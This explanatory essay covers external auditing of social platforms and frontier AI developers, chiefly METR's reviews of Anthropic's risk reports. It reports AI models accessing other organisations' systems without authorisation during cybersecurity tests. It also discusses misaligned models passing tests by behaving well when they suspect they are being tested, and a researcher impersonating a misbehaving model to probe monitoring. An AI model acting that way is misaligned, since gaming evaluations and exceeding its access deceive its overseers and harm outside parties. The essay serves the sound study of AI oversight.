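Outsiders can run this kind of test on a social network without the company's help. Solarova and colleagues call the method algorithmic auditing and want audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to include it. Researchers write a script for automated accounts or recruited people to follow, record what the platform shows each account, and look for differences.

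A conventional auditor can confirm that a platform offers a setting for recommendations that don't use profiling. Simulated users can show whether the setting still has any effect after three more weeks of use. Researchers can also run the same script on several platforms, which would avoid auditors testing the same rule in different ways.

Solarova and colleagues illustrate the method with a design for testing the DSA's ban on profiled advertising to minors:

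1. The researchers create two sets of accounts that differ only in age. One set belongs to users aged 14 to 17 and the other to users aged 18 to 25.
2. They give each account an interest, such as beauty, gaming or fitness, and spread the interests evenly across ages, genders and EU countries.
3. Each account builds up a history by searching for videos on its topic and watching them.
4. The accounts then use the platform for up to an hour a day, for example over 20 days.
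5. The researchers count the advertisements that match each account's interest.

If the minors do not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults, the researchers conclude that the platform is profiling minors.

This last step is weaker than the rest. The DSA forbids platforms to show any profiled advertising to users they know to be minors, but the researchers only test whether minors see less of it than adults. The result also depends on how much data they collect, so the same platform behaviour can lead to opposite findings. Suppose 40 percent of the advertisements shown to adults match their interests, and 30 percent of those shown to minors do. If the researchers record 50 advertisements for each group, they find 20 matches against 15. That difference could easily be chance, so they report a breach. If they record 1,000 for each group, they find 400 against 300, which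 chance could hardly explain, so they clear the platform.

A comparison among minors would fit the rule better. If the platform doesn't profile them, 15-year-olds who have watched gaming videos for weeks should see about as many gaming advertisements as 15-year-olds who have watched fitness videos. The researchers would have to play the same videos on every account while counting the advertisements, because a platform can place gaming advertisements next to gaming videos without profiling anyone. Too little data would favour the platform in this test, because a real difference could go undetected, so the researchers would need to fix the sample size beforehand.

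The simulated 15-year-olds give their true ages, so neither version would show how a platform treats children who lie about their age. Researchers could add accounts that claim to be 19 and behave like children. But to prove a breach, they would have to show that the platform knew "with reasonable certainty" that these users were minors, and the company holds that evidence.

Simulated users have other limits. Two accounts with identical histories can see different advertisements, so researchers need matched pairs to measure normal variation before they attribute a difference to age. Small choices, such as the length of each session, can also change the result. Platforms change quickly too. TikTok's feature for explaining its recommendations had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper.

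The accounts are also unrealistic, because researchers mostly write the scripts by intuition. Real teenagers do not watch fitness videos for exactly an hour a day. Solarova and colleagues cite a study that found such audits hard to replicate, which is a serious weakness in evidence that a regulator might use to justify a fine. They expect the methods to improve, and they want them to supplement conventional audits, not replace them. An audit with simulated users can't show whether a platform has enough moderators or who approved a risky feature.

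### Four levels of assurance

Frontier developers are harder to test from outside, because some of the risk comes from unreleased models and from decisions they make in private. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have secure access to non-public information. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit supports.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
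|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less on the company's word | Conclusions about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Conclusions about the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
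| AAL-4 | No assumption that the company is honest | Ruling out any deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

These levels, unlike reasonable and limited assurance, mainly describe how much the auditor has to trust the company. An auditor could check a developer's test reports thoroughly and still have to assume that the developer handed over all of them.

To depend less on that assumption, auditors need access to the model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff. Combining these sources lets auditors check one against another. For example, if a developer discloses nine training runs but used enough computing power for ten, the auditor knows to ask about the difference. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria, instead of only checking the ones the company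 selected.

The work would continue between reports. Auditors would examine matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. They would do an extra review after a new model or a serious incident, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes from day to day. This is a demanding programme. Some of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more audits, but they describe their own field's best work as only the first of the four levels.

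### METR's review of a risk report

METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and reviews developers' claims about risk. In October 2026 it published a review of the misalignment section of the *Risk Report* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Anthropic builds its argument in that section from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might recognise tests more often than it believes.

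Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much less to work with than the proposals above would give reviewers. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* is based solely on the internal version of the report, and they call their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments, none to their conclusions.

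METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. METR put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, which is meant to give models acceptable goals. The conclusion is therefore less likely to hold for later models, which will normally be more capable. A customer who remembers only that METR agreed the risk was low could keep relying on the review after the main reason for its conclusion no longer applied.

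Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods behind it would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A favourable result from such methods is weak evidence, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. A safe model gets a clean test result 95 percent of the time, and a misaligned one 80 percent of the time, because it behaves well when it suspects a test. After a clean result, the chance that the model is misaligned is

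(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The developer can truthfully report that the model passed, even though the risk has hardly fallen. If only 10 percent of misaligned models got a clean result, the same calculation would put the risk at about 1.2 percent. Readers therefore need to know how often a test misses the problem as well as what it found.

The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since examples of failure can help an attacker, but someone who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring.

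A reader could not tell from a redaction note of the kind California and New York require, such as "details of internal monitoring", whether the missing details made the company look better or worse. A reviewer who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions can report that without disclosing the details.

### When the document is wrong and the conclusion is right

METR had judged a document's evidence separately from its conclusion before. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

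METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. But it agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The report was inadequate, even though its conclusion was probably correct. A reviewer without access to the model would have had much less basis for judging the conclusion correct.

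Access has varied a great deal between reviews. For a 2025 pilot, METR had redacted and unredacted drafts and other material from Anthropic, as well as written answers and interviews, according to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public version and answers to over two dozen questions. The October review of misalignment was done without interviews or answers to questions, although it came later and concerned more capable models.

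Some reviews combine company information with a little testing. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well the model could do AI research. It relied mainly on Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tasks of its own, such as an open-ended research project. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The term "independent evaluation" fairly describes the tests METR ran, but a reader could easily assume METR had produced the 212 scores too.

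### What reviewers learn from the inside

A reviewer inside the company can test whether a safeguard works instead of reading about it. One METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI model to see whether the company's monitoring software would notice. METR (2026) reports that the test exposed weaknesses, but also gave reason to think they would be very hard for current models to exploit. Reviewers would probably not have learned either of these things from a policy document.

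Sharing records with an outsider can also lead a company to find its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did in each test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident.

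Checking the records already in hand could not have revealed the missing ones, as with the spreadsheet that left out rejected women. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar or greater severity. Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, but it might have done so later or not at all if it had not been preparing for an outside reader.

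Anthropic announced wider access for METR on 15 October, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Six METR staff received company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

A company's power to block a review matters even when the company doesn't use it. Readers of the October review know that Anthropic let it through unchanged, but they can't know whether the company blocked others. New York's unpublished bias audits create the same problem.

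METR used its wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. The October review covered a different subject, so comparing the two reviews doesn't show how much the wider access changed METR's view.

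The other result comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The reviewers saw far more than in the October review of misalignment, but the public can check much less of their reasoning. The redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, and readers can't test a different one without seeing it. Deeper access can therefore leave the public more dependent on the reviewers' judgment, even though it reduces how much the reviewers have to trust the company.

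### The dispute over wider access

Trade secrets are the most obvious reason for a company to refuse access. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It can argue that this secrecy also protects the public, if faster progress by other developers would be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their computer systems. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Illinois will allow a similar arrangement.

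They also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. This would help only if the auditor could test the summariser. If the company's own model writes the summary, the auditor is relying on one more record that the company made.

These replies address the reviewer's access but leave the public's problem unsolved. METR's terms partly solve it by allowing METR to disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether METR's findings depend on the redacted material. In the 2025 pilot, METR also judged that the redactions were justified on balance. A company has less reason to redact material that is merely embarrassing if it knows its reviewer will publish such a judgment.

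Security is a harder objection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and a reviewer that holds information about four rivals is an attractive target. METR (2026) reports that in March someone stole a key to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

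Reviewers who work on the company's own hardware take away less information, so there is less to steal. But the company may be able to see what they are looking at. That matters little for a general review of risk, but it could warn the company if the reviewers suspected a particular team of hiding something.

Wider access also costs money and requires auditors, who are scarce. Six reviewers cannot read everything a large developer produces, even with AI's help. Brundage and colleagues would limit the cost by asking only the most advanced developers for AAL-2 in the near term. To increase the supply of auditors, they propose accreditation and groups of firms that combine their expertise. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects the auditors of listed American companies. Such a body could prevent the confusion New York has had over who counts as a legitimate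 auditor, but it would take time to set up, and the first Illinois audits begin in 2028.

Critics also doubt that the reviewers now doing this work are independent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees work in the same shared research centre. Gyges argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw.

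METR's criticism of two Anthropic reports is good evidence that it will publish unwelcome findings but, as with auditors whom platforms pay, doesn't show how social ties affect its judgment in doubtful cases. The objection about METR's authority is stronger. A bank cannot refuse its supervisors access, whereas METR has access because Anthropic chose to give it. A law could make access compulsory, though the Illinois law does not expressly extend compulsory access to model testing.

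With better access, reviewers would still need a standard for what counts as an acceptable result. The auditor in the opening example found that the hiring tool passed 70 older applicants for every 100 younger ones. Under the four-fifths threshold, the tool fails, and another auditor with the same figures would agree. For catastrophic risk, however, developers set their own thresholds, so two reviewers with full access to the same company could agree on every fact about its models and still disagree about whether the risk is low enough.
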